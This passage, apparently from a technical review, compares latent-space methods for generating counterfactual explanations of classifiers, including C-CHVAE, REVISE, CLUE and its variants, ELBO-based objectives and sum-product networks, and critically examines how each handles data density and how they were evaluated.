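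These changes let a viewer see what the biased classifier has learned, whereas a search among pixels might have produced invisible noise. The 17% is harder to interpret. Most blond people in the full set of photographs are women, so the decoder may itself associate blond hair with female faces.

### C-CHVAE: fixed features and mixed data

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, developed a similar idea independently. Their method is the counterfactual conditional heterogeneous autoencoder (C-CHVAE), and they designed it for records such as loan forms. They divide the features into free ones, $x^f$, and protected ones, $x^p$, which the person cannot change. If $z_0$ is the code of the original record, the search solves

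$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\bigl(g(z_0+\delta),\,x^p\bigr)\neq f(x^f,x^p).$$

This problem has no density or threshold and, unlike REVISE's, no distance between records. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that there is no natural way to measure the distance between two occupations and that experts disagree about how difficult changes are, so they use the distance between codes instead. This assumes that nearby codes represent similar people. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* objects that ordinary decoders do not preserve the topology of the data.

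The decoder produces only the free features, and C-CHVAE copies the protected ones from the original record, so the counterfactual cannot change them. In one of the paper's credit datasets, the protected features are age and number of dependents. Because the VAE is conditional on the protected features, the counterfactual for a 22-year-old should have savings that are normal at that age.

The conditioning also changes which density matters. The density of a whole record factorises as

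$$p(x)=p(x^f\,|\,x^p)\,p(x^p),$$

and the second factor is the same for every counterfactual a person could get. Someone with a rare combination of age and dependents might therefore fail the test $p(x')>\gamma$ whatever they did. A threshold on the first factor would avoid this, since it would require only that the free features be common among people like the applicant. C-CHVAE trains its VAE on a lower bound of exactly this conditional density, but the search never evaluates the bound.

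The prior over codes is a mixture of $L$ equally weighted Gaussians. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose this prior to encourage similar people to cluster in the latent space, so that a search starting from one person's code finds similar alternatives first.

Each feature then gets a distribution that suits its type. Monthly income, for example, has a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive values, and the number of late payments has a Poisson distribution, which gives whole numbers. A categorical feature has one probability per category, so a record with a single housing feature could never describe someone who both pays rent and lives for free, the error that Shao and Kersting found with the Wachter search. As in HI-VAE, on which Pawelczyk and colleagues based their model, the features are independent once the code and the protected features are fixed. Any relation between two free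 features must come through the code, so a contradiction like the one between the two bill amounts remains possible.

### Widening shells, and when to give up

C-CHVAE finds $\delta$ by random sampling. It encodes the applicant's record as $z_0$ and draws a batch of codes from a thin shell around it, at distances between $r$ and $r+\Delta r$. It decodes each code, adds the protected features and runs the classifier. If no decision changes, it moves the shell outwards by $\Delta r$ and draws again. Otherwise, it returns the record with a changed decision whose code is closest to $z_0$.

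C-CHVAE stores the smallest and largest values of each coordinate of the code among the training records. If the search goes outside these limits without success, it stops and reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data distribution. This rule, which REVISE lacks, is the closest either method comes to enforcing a threshold.

The limits form a box around the training codes, and much of that box can be empty. Suppose the codes have ten coordinates and are distributed like a standard Gaussian. With 10,000 training records, each coordinate will range from about $-4$ to $4$. The box then includes the corner $(4,\dots,4)$, where the density of codes is more than $10^{32}$ times lower than at a typical code, which is about 3.2 from the origin. The box also includes the gaps between the clusters that the mixture prior encourages. Since the shells widen gradually from a real code, the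 search will usually find a counterfactual before it reaches a far corner. The gaps are a greater concern because they can lie between an applicant and the nearest approved cluster.

### Closeness to real data, and its cost in percentiles

Pawelczyk and colleagues judge the results by two measures from earlier work by Laugel and colleagues (2019). One of them is proximity, which here means closeness to real data and not to the factual input. Let $a$ be the nearest real record to the counterfactual among those that the classifier correctly approves. The proximity score is

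$$P(x')=\frac{d(x',a)}{\min_{b\neq a}d(a,b)},$$

where $b$ ranges over the other correctly approved records. If the counterfactual is two units from $a$, and the nearest neighbour of $a$ is half a unit away, the score is 4 and the counterfactual looks like an outlier.

The other measure, connectedness, is binary. A counterfactual is connected if a chain of points links it to $a$, with every step shorter than some $\varepsilon$ and the same decision at every point. This requirement excludes regions of approved inputs that are separate from all correctly approved people, where the data don't support the classifier's decision.

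Proximity corrects for the local spacing of the data, so it cannot replace a density threshold. A counterfactual 0.1 from its neighbour scores 1 in a crowded region where records are 0.1 apart, and so does one 2 from its neighbour in a sparse region where records are 2 apart. With ten features, the density in the sparse region is lower by a factor of about $20^{10}$, or $10^{13}$. The local outlier factor, which several later benchmarks report, has the same limitation because it compares the density around a point with the density around the point's neighbours, and a value near 1 counts as normal.

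Pawelczyk and colleagues also propose a measure of how difficult the changes are. If $Q_k$ gives the percentile of a value among all people for feature $k$, the total percentile shift is

$$\sum_k\bigl|Q_k(x'_k)-Q_k(x_k)\bigr|,$$

summed over the free features. In their invented example, an applicant is told to raise a monthly income of $2,500 to $10,000 and to reduce five other loans to two. The first change goes from the 40th percentile to the 95th, and the second from the 85th to the 65th. The total shift is 75, and the largest single shift is 55. Unlike a density, these numbers don't depend on whether the bank records income in pounds or pence.

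### The tests of C-CHVAE

The simplest test used 10,000 points from three round clusters in the plane and a classifier that approves a point when its second coordinate is above 6. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE with the method of Ustun, Spangher and Liu and with Growing Spheres, which samples in widening shells around the original input rather than around its latent code. The other two methods changed only the second coordinate, because the classifier uses only that one. This moved the points of the lower right cluster into the upper right corner, where there are no data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals landed in dense regions, and their codes were concentrated in the two latent clusters whose records lie near the decision boundary.

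Pawelczyk and colleagues then used two real credit datasets. In Give Me Some Credit, the classifier predicts whether a borrower will be in financial distress within two years, and in HELOC, whether a homeowner will repay a line of credit. On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE's local-outlier score was up to 20 percentage points better than the other methods' scores, and its advantage in connectedness grew as they increased $\varepsilon$. It also did better on both measures on HELOC, at every setting they tried.

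The counterfactuals were also harder to reach. Their largest percentile shifts were greater than those of the competing methods on both Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, and their total shifts were greater on Give Me Some Credit. Any density constraint adds some difficulty, but part of it may be avoidable here, because C-CHVAE minimises the distance between codes and nothing in its search keeps the percentile shifts low.

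None of the competing methods in this comparison used a generative model. The results are good evidence that searching the latent space works better than ignoring the data distribution, but they don't show whether it works better than a penalty such as CEM's or an explicit density threshold.

### Gradients or random samples

REVISE needs the gradient of the classifier, so it cannot be used with random forests or with a model that a bank offers only through an interface that returns decisions. C-CHVAE can be used in both cases because it uses only the classifier's decisions. Even where gradients exist, they can become almost zero in the decoder or the classifier, as *LeapFactual* (2025) points out, and the gradient-based search then stalls.

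Gradients also work poorly for counts and categories, which do not vary smoothly. Joshi and colleagues modelled the number of months of high spending as a positive real number, so REVISE could suggest 0.05 months. A sampling search does not need gradients, so it can give the classifier whole numbers and single categories.

Sampling scales poorly with the length of the code. Suppose the decision boundary is flat in latent space and lies at distance $D$ from the applicant's code. A random code at distance $1.15D$ crosses the boundary only if its direction is within 30 degrees of the shortest path. One direction in six qualifies when the code has two coordinates, but only about one in 3,500 does when it has ten, the length that Pawelczyk and colleagues used for HELOC. If the batches have far fewer than 3,500 samples, the search will usually widen its shells further and return a more distant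 counterfactual than necessary. A gradient gives the local direction without sampling, but computing it requires backpropagation through two networks at every step. In CARLA's tests on Adult with a neural network, REVISE took 8.3 seconds per person and Growing Spheres took 0.01.

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, compared gradient search in the latent space with search under a reconstruction penalty. Latent-CF is a simplified REVISE, with no distance term in its objective and, in its standard version, a plain autoencoder. It encodes the input and follows the gradient until the classifier's probability reaches a target, usually 0.5. The comparison included the method of Van Looveren and Klaise, which searches the input space using CEM's reconstruction penalty and a term that pulls the result towards typical examples of the other class. The tasks were to turn handwritten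 4s into 9s and the reverse, and to change the predictions for 1,000 borrowers whom a classifier expected to default, using six features of each loan.

| Method | Digits: typicality | Digits: pixels changed | Digits: seconds | Loans: typicality | Loans: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on inputs | 0.105 | 97% | 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.7 |
| The same, with Wachter's weighted distance | 0.131 | 47% | 0.4 | 0.039 | 1.1 |
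| Reconstruction penalty and typical examples | 0.129 | 16% | 7.3 | 0.041 | 2.6 |
| Latent-CF, plain autoencoder | 0.133 | 30% | 1.4 | 0.043 | 0.2 |
| Latent-CF, VAE | 0.133 | 29% | 1.3 | 0.041 | 0.3 |

Latent-CF was clearly faster than the penalty method, although Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their implementation of Latent-CF benefited from automatic differentiation. Its lead in typicality was small, and on the digits it barely beat Wachter's weighted distance, which uses no autoencoder.

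The typicality score is also a poor test of what a latent search is supposed to achieve. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the density of each feature separately among real examples of the target class, then averaged over the features. An applicant whose age, debt and savings were each common would score well even if nobody had that combination. The size of the changes to the loans is more informative. On average, gradient descent on the inputs changed the applicant's income by 59%, compared with 43% for the penalty method and 32% for Latent-CF with a plain autoencoder.

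The plain autoencoder, which defines no density, did about as well as the VAE on digits and slightly better on loans. If the VAE's estimate of how common inputs are had helped much, we would expect the VAE to do better. The score is a weak measure, but the result suggests that the benefit came from restricting counterfactuals to the decoder's range.

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) uses a VAE that gives each predicted class its own latent clusters. To advise an applicant, the method draws a straight line from the applicant's code to the centre of an approved cluster, decodes points along it and checks which the classifier approves. This avoids both random sampling and gradient search. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works with random forests. On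 four datasets it always found a valid counterfactual and had the best local outlier factors of the methods compared.

Mixed data remain difficult even for this newer model. Jiang and colleagues trained one random forest on real records and another on records generated by the VAE, then tested both on real records, with the original classifier's predictions as labels. On two datasets with only continuous features, the second forest was at most about three percentage points less accurate than the first. On Adult, seven of the thirteen features are categorical. When the original classifier for that dataset was a random forest, the second forest's accuracy was 81%, compared with 94% for the first.

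### The best case for latent search

Joshi and colleagues describe their method as following "high probability paths" from the original record to a better outcome. A defender of this view can argue that an explicit threshold adds little once the decoder is good. The threshold $\gamma$ has no natural value, and a density over mixed amounts, counts and categories is awkward to define. The decoder has learned from real people's data which values go together, including combinations nobody could have written a rule for. The search starts from a real person and usually makes a short move, and C-CHVAE stops if the search moves too far away. On this view, contradictory bills are faults of one early model that better training would remove.

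The strongest recent evidence for this comes from Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets. They measured plausibility with a separate normalising flow, a model that can compute its density exactly, fitted to the records of each predicted class. C-CHVAE had near-perfect validity, and its counterfactuals had high densities under the flow. In this respect Furman and colleagues group it with PPCEF, which uses such a flow in its search. C-CHVAE was also the fastest of the seven methods in their main comparison of explanations for individual people. A search that never computes a density can therefore reach regions that are dense under a separate model, at least on average.

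REVISE's results are less consistent. In CARLA, Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the share of each counterfactual's five nearest real neighbours that had the same, desired prediction. On Give Me Some Credit, the share was 100% for REVISE with both classifiers, compared with 40% for Growing Spheres with the neural network. On Adult, REVISE's share was 62% with logistic regression but only 20% with the neural network, lower than for most methods without a generative model. The set of records that a decoder can produce does not depend on the classifier, so the difference between the two classifiers on Adult must come from where in that set the search ended. Under REVISE's objective, that depends on the classifier and the distance.

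Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, reran both methods on four datasets while testing a method of their own, and the results varied even more. On Folktables, a large set of census records, both methods always changed the decision, and their counterfactuals had an average local outlier factor of 1.00. On Adult, C-CHVAE always changed the decision but had an average factor of 16, while REVISE had an average factor of 1.05 but changed the decision for only 54% of people. On a census dataset with 41 attributes, REVISE changed the decision for 28% of people and C-CHVAE for 48%, and REVISE's average factor was 116.

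These factors need careful interpretation, because Markou and colleagues define them by comparing each counterfactual with the other counterfactuals rather than with real records, and a few extreme cases can dominate an average. The low success rates are harder to explain, given how well C-CHVAE did in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues. Latent search seems to depend heavily on the dataset and on how each VAE is trained. One can catch the failures by scoring every counterfactual with a separate density model, as Furman and colleagues did, but could equally well use that model in the search.

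## Searching the latent space for a more certain prediction: CLUE

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), by Antorán and colleagues, looks for a similar input for which the model's prediction is more certain, whereas REVISE and C-CHVAE look for one that gets a different decision. With CLUE, the predicted class may change or stay the same.

CLUE's counterfactuals also serve a different purpose, as they help explain why a model is uncertain. In COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants used to predict who will reoffend, the model was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one previous conviction. It became more certain when CLUE reduced the charge to a misdemeanour and removed the conviction. It also became more certain when CLUE kept both but changed her to a man aged 25 to 45. The second change is useless as advice, but it might lead a data scientist to check whether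 the training data contain enough older women with similar records.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Antorán and colleagues designed CLUE for Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary network has one value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over the weights, which is wide where the training data leave them undetermined. To make a prediction, the team averages the outputs of many networks with weights drawn from this distribution (300 for handwritten digits, 100 for tables). For classification, they measure uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction,

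$$\mathcal H(y|x)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For numerical predictions, they use the standard deviation.

Suppose two sampled networks both give a borrower a 50% chance of default. Their average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69. The average and its entropy would be the same if one network predicted default with certainty and the other predicted repayment with certainty. In the first case, both networks predict 50% because the borrower's record doesn't determine the outcome, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In the second, their predictions differ because the training data haven't determined the weights, which is epistemic uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions measures the aleatoric part (0.69 in the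 first case, 0 in the second), and the rest of the total entropy is epistemic.

Only epistemic uncertainty is closely related to data density. It tends to grow in sparse regions and away from the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty is high where classes overlap, which can be where data is dense.

### The objective and the search

With the decoder $g$ and the original input $x$, CLUE minimises

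$$\mathcal L(z)=\mathcal H\bigl(y\,|\,g(z)\bigr)+\lambda_x\lVert g(z)-x\rVert_1+\lambda_y\,d_y .$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the decoded input. The second is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. In the third, $d_y$ measures how much the prediction has changed, but Antorán and colleagues set $\lambda_y$ to zero in their main experiments.

Like REVISE, CLUE starts at the encoder's code for $x$ and follows the gradient of its objective through the decoder. It updates the code with Adam, a gradient method that scales the step separately for each coordinate. The search runs for 3 to 35 steps, and stops early if the objective falls by less than a hundredth of its starting value in three consecutive steps. At the learning rate of 0.1, Adam typically moves a coordinate by at most about 0.1 per step, so 35 steps can move it by about 3.5 standard deviations of a standard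 Gaussian prior.

CLUE's objective has no term that rewards high density or a probable code. Adding $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ would discourage codes that are improbable under a standard Gaussian prior.

Because of this omission, the search can end at an input with very low density. Suppose a classifier uses one feature $x$ and gives class 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the original value is 0, and the decoder can produce any value. Moving away from 0 lowers the entropy, and the distance term, weighted by $\lambda_x$, limits how far the search moves. The objective is lowest at about 3.5 in either direction with $\lambda_x=0.1$, and at about 6.5 with $\lambda_x=0.01$. If the feature has a standard Gaussian distribution, the density at 6.5 is about three million times lower than at 3.5. The two solutions depend on the classifier and the weight, and would be the same if the feature had any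 other distribution.

The uncertainty in this example is purely aleatoric. When the objective includes epistemic uncertainty, the first term can partly make up for the missing density term, because a good Bayesian neural network should become less certain as the input moves away from the data. Antorán and colleagues observed this when they sampled from a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space. Codes between the clusters of real digits or far from the centre decoded to poor digits, and the network was uncertain about them. CLUE would tend to avoid such codes because its objective penalises uncertainty, whereas a search for a changed decision has no similar penalty.

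This protection depends on the network being uncertain about inputs far from the data. On a toy dataset of two crescents, the epistemic uncertainty of the team's Bayesian network grew only in the vertical direction, so the network could still be certain about an input far to one side of the data. The noisy digit that the team made with a single gradient step in pixel space also received a confident prediction. CLUE also works with ordinary networks, but these express only aleatoric uncertainty, so the first term then offers no such protection.

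### A generative model as the true data source

Testing whether CLUEs lie in dense regions requires the true density, which is unknown for real data. Antorán and colleagues therefore generate data from a known source. They train a variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC), a VAE that can predict any subset of the variables from the rest, on a real dataset with its labels, and then treat the VAEAC's distribution as the true one. They train the Bayesian network and CLUE's own VAE on artificial records and labels drawn from the VAEAC. Then they draw more records and explain the ones the network is uncertain about.

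The VAEAC gives the true probability of each label for any input, so the team can check whether a counterfactual removes real ambiguity or only exploits a weakness of the network. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the network, so it has no true value in the VAEAC. The team instead measures how much the network's error falls when the VAEAC supplies the correct labels.

The VAEAC also supplies $p_{\mathrm{gt}}(x)$, the "ground truth" density, which the team has to estimate by importance sampling:

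$$\log p_{\mathrm{gt}}(x)\approx\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p\bigl(x\,|\,z(u_k)\bigr)\,p(u_k)}{q(u_k|x)},\qquad u_k\sim q(u|x).$$

Here $u$ is the code of a second VAE, fitted to the codes of the first to get sharper samples, and $z(u)$ is the first-level code that $u$ decodes to. Sampling from the encoder $q$ favours codes likely to have produced $x$, and dividing by $q(u_k|x)$ corrects for this. The logarithm of such an average tends to be too low, by an amount that can vary between inputs.

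### The density scores

Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with two other methods on five datasets. Sensitivity analysis takes one step in the input space in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest. U-FIDO, which they adapted from an earlier method for explaining classifications, selects some features and replaces them with values that a generative model predicts from the rest.

The score combines the uncertainty a method removes with the log-density its counterfactuals lose relative to the original inputs. The team scales each quantity by the largest value that CLUE or U-FIDO reached on that task, then plots the two against each other for a range of weights. Each method's score is the distance from the origin to the nearest point on its curve. With this scaling, scores run from 0 (best) to $1/\sqrt2$.

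| Dataset | Uncertainty | Sensitivity analysis | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | epistemic | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0 |
| Law students' grades | aleatoric | 0.672 | 0.070 | 0 |
| COMPAS | epistemic | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| COMPAS | aleatoric | 0.122 | 0.044 | 0.303 |
| Wine quality | epistemic | 0.691 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Wine quality | aleatoric | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0 |
| Credit card default | epistemic | 0.623 | 0 | 0.233 |
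| Credit card default | aleatoric | 0.454 | 0.009 | 0.628 |
| MNIST digits | epistemic | 0.682 | 0.273 | 0.450 |
| MNIST digits | aleatoric | 0.698 | 0.146 | 0.516 |

Antorán and colleagues write that CLUE performs best in eight of the ten tasks, but in their table it has the best score in only six. U-FIDO has the best score in three, and all three methods tie in one. CLUE does beat sensitivity analysis in eight tasks.

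All three methods scored $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ for epistemic uncertainty on COMPAS. This tie is not much of an achievement, because a method that leaves every input unchanged gets the same score by removing no uncertainty and losing no density. Sensitivity analysis also did little better than this on MNIST.

CLUE had the best score on all four tasks from the two datasets with the most features, credit card default and MNIST, where realistic inputs make up the smallest part of the input space. When the team measured distance from the original input instead of lost density, CLUE scored best on only four of the ten tasks. It therefore seems better at keeping inputs likely than at keeping changes small.

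A counterfactual can have a low score and still have low density. The score combines density with how much uncertainty the counterfactual removes, and it penalises low density only when it is below that of the original input. The original input is one of the most uncertain in the dataset, and some inputs are uncertain because they are rare. A counterfactual as rare as the original therefore gets no density penalty, although it might fail any reasonable threshold $\gamma$.

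### Judging one VAE by another

CLUE generates its counterfactuals with a VAE, and the data source used to evaluate them is also a VAE. Antorán and colleagues consider whether this favours CLUE and give three reasons to think it doesn't. First, VAEs are so flexible that using one as the ground truth leaves little structure for another to exploit. Second, the true uncertainty depends only on the labels given the inputs, and CLUE's VAE isn't trained on the labels. Third, U-FIDO also uses a generative model, so it should benefit equally.

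The argument about labels addresses only half of the score, since density depends only on the inputs. The team accepts that the density measure relies most on the VAEAC. The comparison with U-FIDO is more convincing, because U-FIDO's generative model is itself a VAEAC and should match the artificial data at least as well as CLUE's does. Similarity between models therefore probably doesn't explain CLUE's lead over U-FIDO on the larger datasets.

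It could still explain part of CLUE's lead over sensitivity analysis, which uses no generative model. On each dataset, the VAEAC and CLUE's VAE have codes of the same length, such as eight numbers for credit card default. The artificial records therefore lie near a surface with as many dimensions as CLUE's VAE can represent, which may not be true of real records.

The team's check on real data suggests that this matters. On the real credit card records, sensitivity analysis produced counterfactuals closer to the training data than CLUE did, although CLUE had easily outperformed it on the artificial version of the same dataset. The two results do not strictly conflict. Sensitivity analysis changes a real record directly, so a small step leaves it near real records, whereas CLUE replaces the whole record with the decoder's version. Closeness to the training data also doesn't measure density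 or how much uncertainty a method removed. Even so, CLUE's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to the only measure here that doesn't depend on a VAE.

### Whether people could predict the model's uncertainty

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUEs help people understand a model. Each survey question showed a record the network was uncertain about and a similar record it was certain about. Participants then predicted whether the network would be certain about a third record. The survey had 18 questions, nine about law students and nine about COMPAS defendants. Ten students with some training in machine learning took each version, and the versions differed only in where the certain record came from.

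| Source of the certain record | All questions | Network certain about the third record | Network uncertain about the third record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Real record chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Real record chosen at random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 53% | 21% | 93% |

Almost all participants recognised the records the network was uncertain about, even with a random comparison. CLUE made a difference on the records the network was certain about. Without it, participants wrongly called most of these uncertain, perhaps because they had seen a closely matched uncertain record but no useful example of a certain one.

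The significance tests treat the 180 answers in each version as independent observations, although each participant gave 18 of them. This overstates the evidence, but a lead of 20 percentage points is large enough to take seriously.

Surprisingly, records invented by a VAE helped more than real ones chosen by people. Antorán and colleagues suggest that CLUE's records show more typical combinations of features and so apply to more cases. That would be a reason to constrain counterfactuals by density, but the study did not compare the densities of the two kinds of record. The network's gradients alone might explain the result, because CLUE could use them to find which features affected the network's uncertainty and the people who chose the pairs could not.

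For a smaller study, the team took a training set of the digits four, seven and nine and removed 520 sevens that had a dash through the stem or closely resembled ones that did. They did the same for fours with a closed top. The network trained on the remaining digits was uncertain about both styles. Five graduate students who saw only labelled examples predicted its uncertainty correctly 67% of the time. Five others, who also saw how CLUE would change the uncertain digits, were correct 88% of the time.

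### When the VAE removes the uncertainty itself

An uncertain input often has an unusual feature, such as a broken stroke, that a weak VAE may fail to reproduce. The reconstruction then looks more ordinary than the original, and the model is more certain about it before the search even begins. As with REVISE, the explanation would then include the VAE's errors, which may not be what made the model uncertain.

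Antorán and colleagues tested this by varying the VAE's capacity. On MNIST, passing uncertain digits through low-capacity VAEs greatly reduced the network's uncertainty about them, and the CLUEs contained many unnecessary changes. As capacity grew, the reconstructions preserved more of the original uncertainty, and the CLUEs reached the same low uncertainty with smaller changes. Datasets with more features needed longer codes for CLUE to work well.

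To hide the remaining reconstruction errors, the team shows users only some of the changes. For numerical features, they highlight a change only if it moves the value by at least 15 percentile points. For images, they square the difference in each pixel and keep its sign, so that small differences fade. This makes the explanations easier to read, but the model still evaluates the input with all the changes.

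The capacity test gives reason to doubt that the decoder's range is a sufficient constraint. CLUE needs a decoder that can reproduce unusual inputs, because otherwise it explains the VAE's errors. But such a decoder can also output unusual inputs as counterfactuals. The better the VAE is for explaining uncertainty, the fewer rare inputs its range excludes. CLUE must then rely on the uncertainty term to avoid these inputs, with the limitations described above.

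### Limiting the distance between codes: δ-CLUE

CLUE does not limit how far the code may move. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) keeps CLUE's objective but requires the code to stay within a distance $\delta$ of the original input's code $z_0$. If a gradient step takes the code outside this ball, the method moves it back to the nearest point on the surface. It repeats the search from different starting points in the ball and returns every result whose uncertainty is below a threshold, so an ambiguous digit might yield both a clear 7 and a clear 9.

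They tested it on the eight most uncertain MNIST digits, with $\delta$ between 0.5 and 3.5. Larger balls gave lower uncertainty but greater distance from the original digit. With small balls, nearly all solutions lay on the ball's surface, so the limit, rather than the distance term, determined how far the search went. Setting $\delta$ therefore gives users direct control over the search distance, which CLUE lacks.

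However, $\delta$ controls similarity, which can conflict with density. The ball surrounds the code of an uncertain input. If that input is rare, a small ball may contain only codes for other rare inputs, and reaching a common one would require a larger $\delta$. A density threshold would instead exclude rare inputs, however close they were.

### One shift for a whole group: GLAM-CLUE

CLUE has to run a new search for every input. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, replace these searches with a single shift $\theta$ in the latent space, which they learn once for a whole group. To make uncertain 4s into certain 4s, for example, their method GLAM-CLUE encodes each digit, adds the same $\theta$ to its code and decodes the result. If $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the codes of the uncertain examples and $A$ is the set of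 certain ones, training minimises

$$\lambda_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\bigl\lVert g(z_i+\theta)-a\bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

The second term pulls each decoded digit towards the nearest certain example, so this objective, unlike CLUE's, refers directly to real data. It still doesn't measure density, because a lone, odd-looking example in $A$ attracts nearby outputs as strongly as one among hundreds of similar digits. The objective doesn't include the model's uncertainty either, which affects $\theta$ only through the division of examples into certain and uncertain.

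On MNIST, GLAM-CLUE took about 18 seconds to train and then 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 seconds per digit for CLUE. It reached a similar balance of uncertainty and distance. For uncertain 4s, the network classified 98% of GLAM-CLUE's results as 4s, compared with 87% of the results from CLUE, which isn't designed to produce a particular class.

Ley and colleagues also trained the shift with CLUEs in place of the real certain digits, and this worked better. They conclude that CLUEs capture the properties of uncertainty more reliably than the training data do. But they scored the results by uncertainty plus weighted distance, the quantity CLUE minimises, so examples produced by CLUE had an advantage. This version also loses the direct link to real data, because the outputs now move towards other decoder outputs.

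The shift is easy to inspect because it is the same for every member of the group. But a single shift doesn't work if uncertain inputs surround the certain ones in the latent space, because the uncertain inputs then need to move in different directions. Ley and colleagues suggest dividing such a group into clusters with a shift for each, or learning a more complex mapping, which gives up the simple global explanation.

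## The case for a density that can be computed exactly

None of the latent searches described so far evaluates the density of the counterfactual it returns. Shao and Kersting argue that an explicit density threshold is infeasible with a VAE because its density cannot be computed exactly, and they use a sum-product network instead.

### How far the bound can mislead

The computable substitute for a VAE's log-density is the ELBO, $\mathcal L(x)$. It is lower than the log-density by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x))$, which measures the mismatch between the encoder's distribution of codes and the true posterior. Because this gap varies between inputs, the ELBO can rank candidates differently from the log-density. Suppose candidate A has a log-density of −100 and a gap of 8, while candidate B has a log-density of −103 and a gap of 2. The density at A is about 20 times the density at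 B, but A's ELBO is −108 and B's is −105, so a search that maximises the ELBO would select B over A.

Gaps of this size are easy to produce. A typical encoder treats the coordinates of the code as independent, even when they are correlated in the true posterior. If the posterior is Gaussian and two coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, the gap is at least $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.99^2)$, or about 2. Four such pairs raise this minimum to about 8. The gap may also be larger for counterfactuals than for real records, because training fits the encoder only to real records.

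The objection is too strong, however, because an explicit constraint is feasible. The KL divergence is never negative, so any candidate with $\mathcal L(x')>\log\gamma$ also has $\log p_\theta(x')>\log\gamma$. A threshold on the ELBO would therefore never admit a candidate whose density under the VAE is too low. But it would reject some candidates whose density is high enough, including both A and B if $\log\gamma$ were −104. The search might then return a more distant counterfactual than necessary, or none at all.

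Importance sampling, which Antorán and colleagues used to score CLUE's results, can narrow the gap by averaging over $K$ codes from the encoder before taking the logarithm. With $K=1$, the expected value of this estimate is the ELBO, and it approaches the log-density as $K$ grows. Each evaluation takes $K$ passes through the decoder, so a search of 1,000 steps with 1,000 codes per step needs a million passes. The estimate is random, but it rarely overstates the density by much. The expected value of the average inside the logarithm is the true density, so by Markov's inequality the chance of overstating the log-density by more than 5 is below 1%. To reduce computation, a search could use the ELBO at every step and the estimate with many codes only for the final candidate.

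### The ELBO as a term in the objective

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, put the ELBO directly into a counterfactual search. Their method, PSCE, explains Bayesian classifiers and starts from the factual input. It solves

$$\min_{x'}\;R(x')+\lambda_3\lVert\mu(x')-\mu(x)\rVert_2^2-\lambda_5\,\mathcal L(x').$$

Here $\mu$ is the encoder's mean code, and $R$ combines three terms, which respectively favour the desired class, a high probability for it, and agreement among the networks that the Bayesian classifier averages. Like CEM, the search changes the input itself, but it penalises a low ELBO instead of reconstruction error.

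PSCE still has no threshold, so the ELBO term rewards extra density even when the candidate is already common enough, and a large enough improvement in the other terms can outweigh a low ELBO. A penalty that applied only below a threshold would avoid the first problem.

Duell and Fan compared PSCE with two other methods for Bayesian classifiers on five datasets. One measure was Van Looveren and Klaise's ratio of reconstruction errors, which is below 1 when a counterfactual resembles its new class more than its old one. With Bayesian neural networks, PSCE had the lowest ratio on four datasets, including 0.98 on handwritten digits, where the others had 1.23 and 1.64. On breast cancer data it had the highest, at 1.55. The methods differ in several terms, so we can't tell from these results how much the ELBO contributed.

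A variational bound in the objective doesn't always concern data density. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) trains a network that produces counterfactuals in a single pass, and its training objective contains a lower bound on the log-probability that the classifier gives the desired prediction. The KL term keeps the codes close to the prior, but no term measures how common the resulting input is.

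### How a sum-product network computes a density

A sum-product network avoids the VAE's integral by building its density from operations that a computer can carry out exactly. Each leaf is a simple distribution over one feature. A product node multiplies distributions over separate sets of features, which treats those sets as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same features.

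Suppose that a bank has two groups of applicants. The first makes up 60% of the total, and 90% of its members rent and 20% have high savings. In the second group, 10% rent and 70% have high savings. If the two features are independent within each group, the probability that an applicant rents and has high savings is

$$0.6\times0.9\times0.2+0.4\times0.1\times0.7=0.136 .$$

Over all applicants, 58% rent and 40% have high savings, so treating the two features as independent across the whole population would give 0.232. The sum node accounts for renters' tendency to have lower savings. Real networks stack many such nodes, but a single pass from the leaves to the top still gives the exact density.

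The same network can ignore a feature by setting its leaves to 1. Two passes are therefore enough to compute how common an applicant's savings are among people of the same age. This would allow a threshold on the conditional density, which doesn't penalise people for rare features they cannot change.

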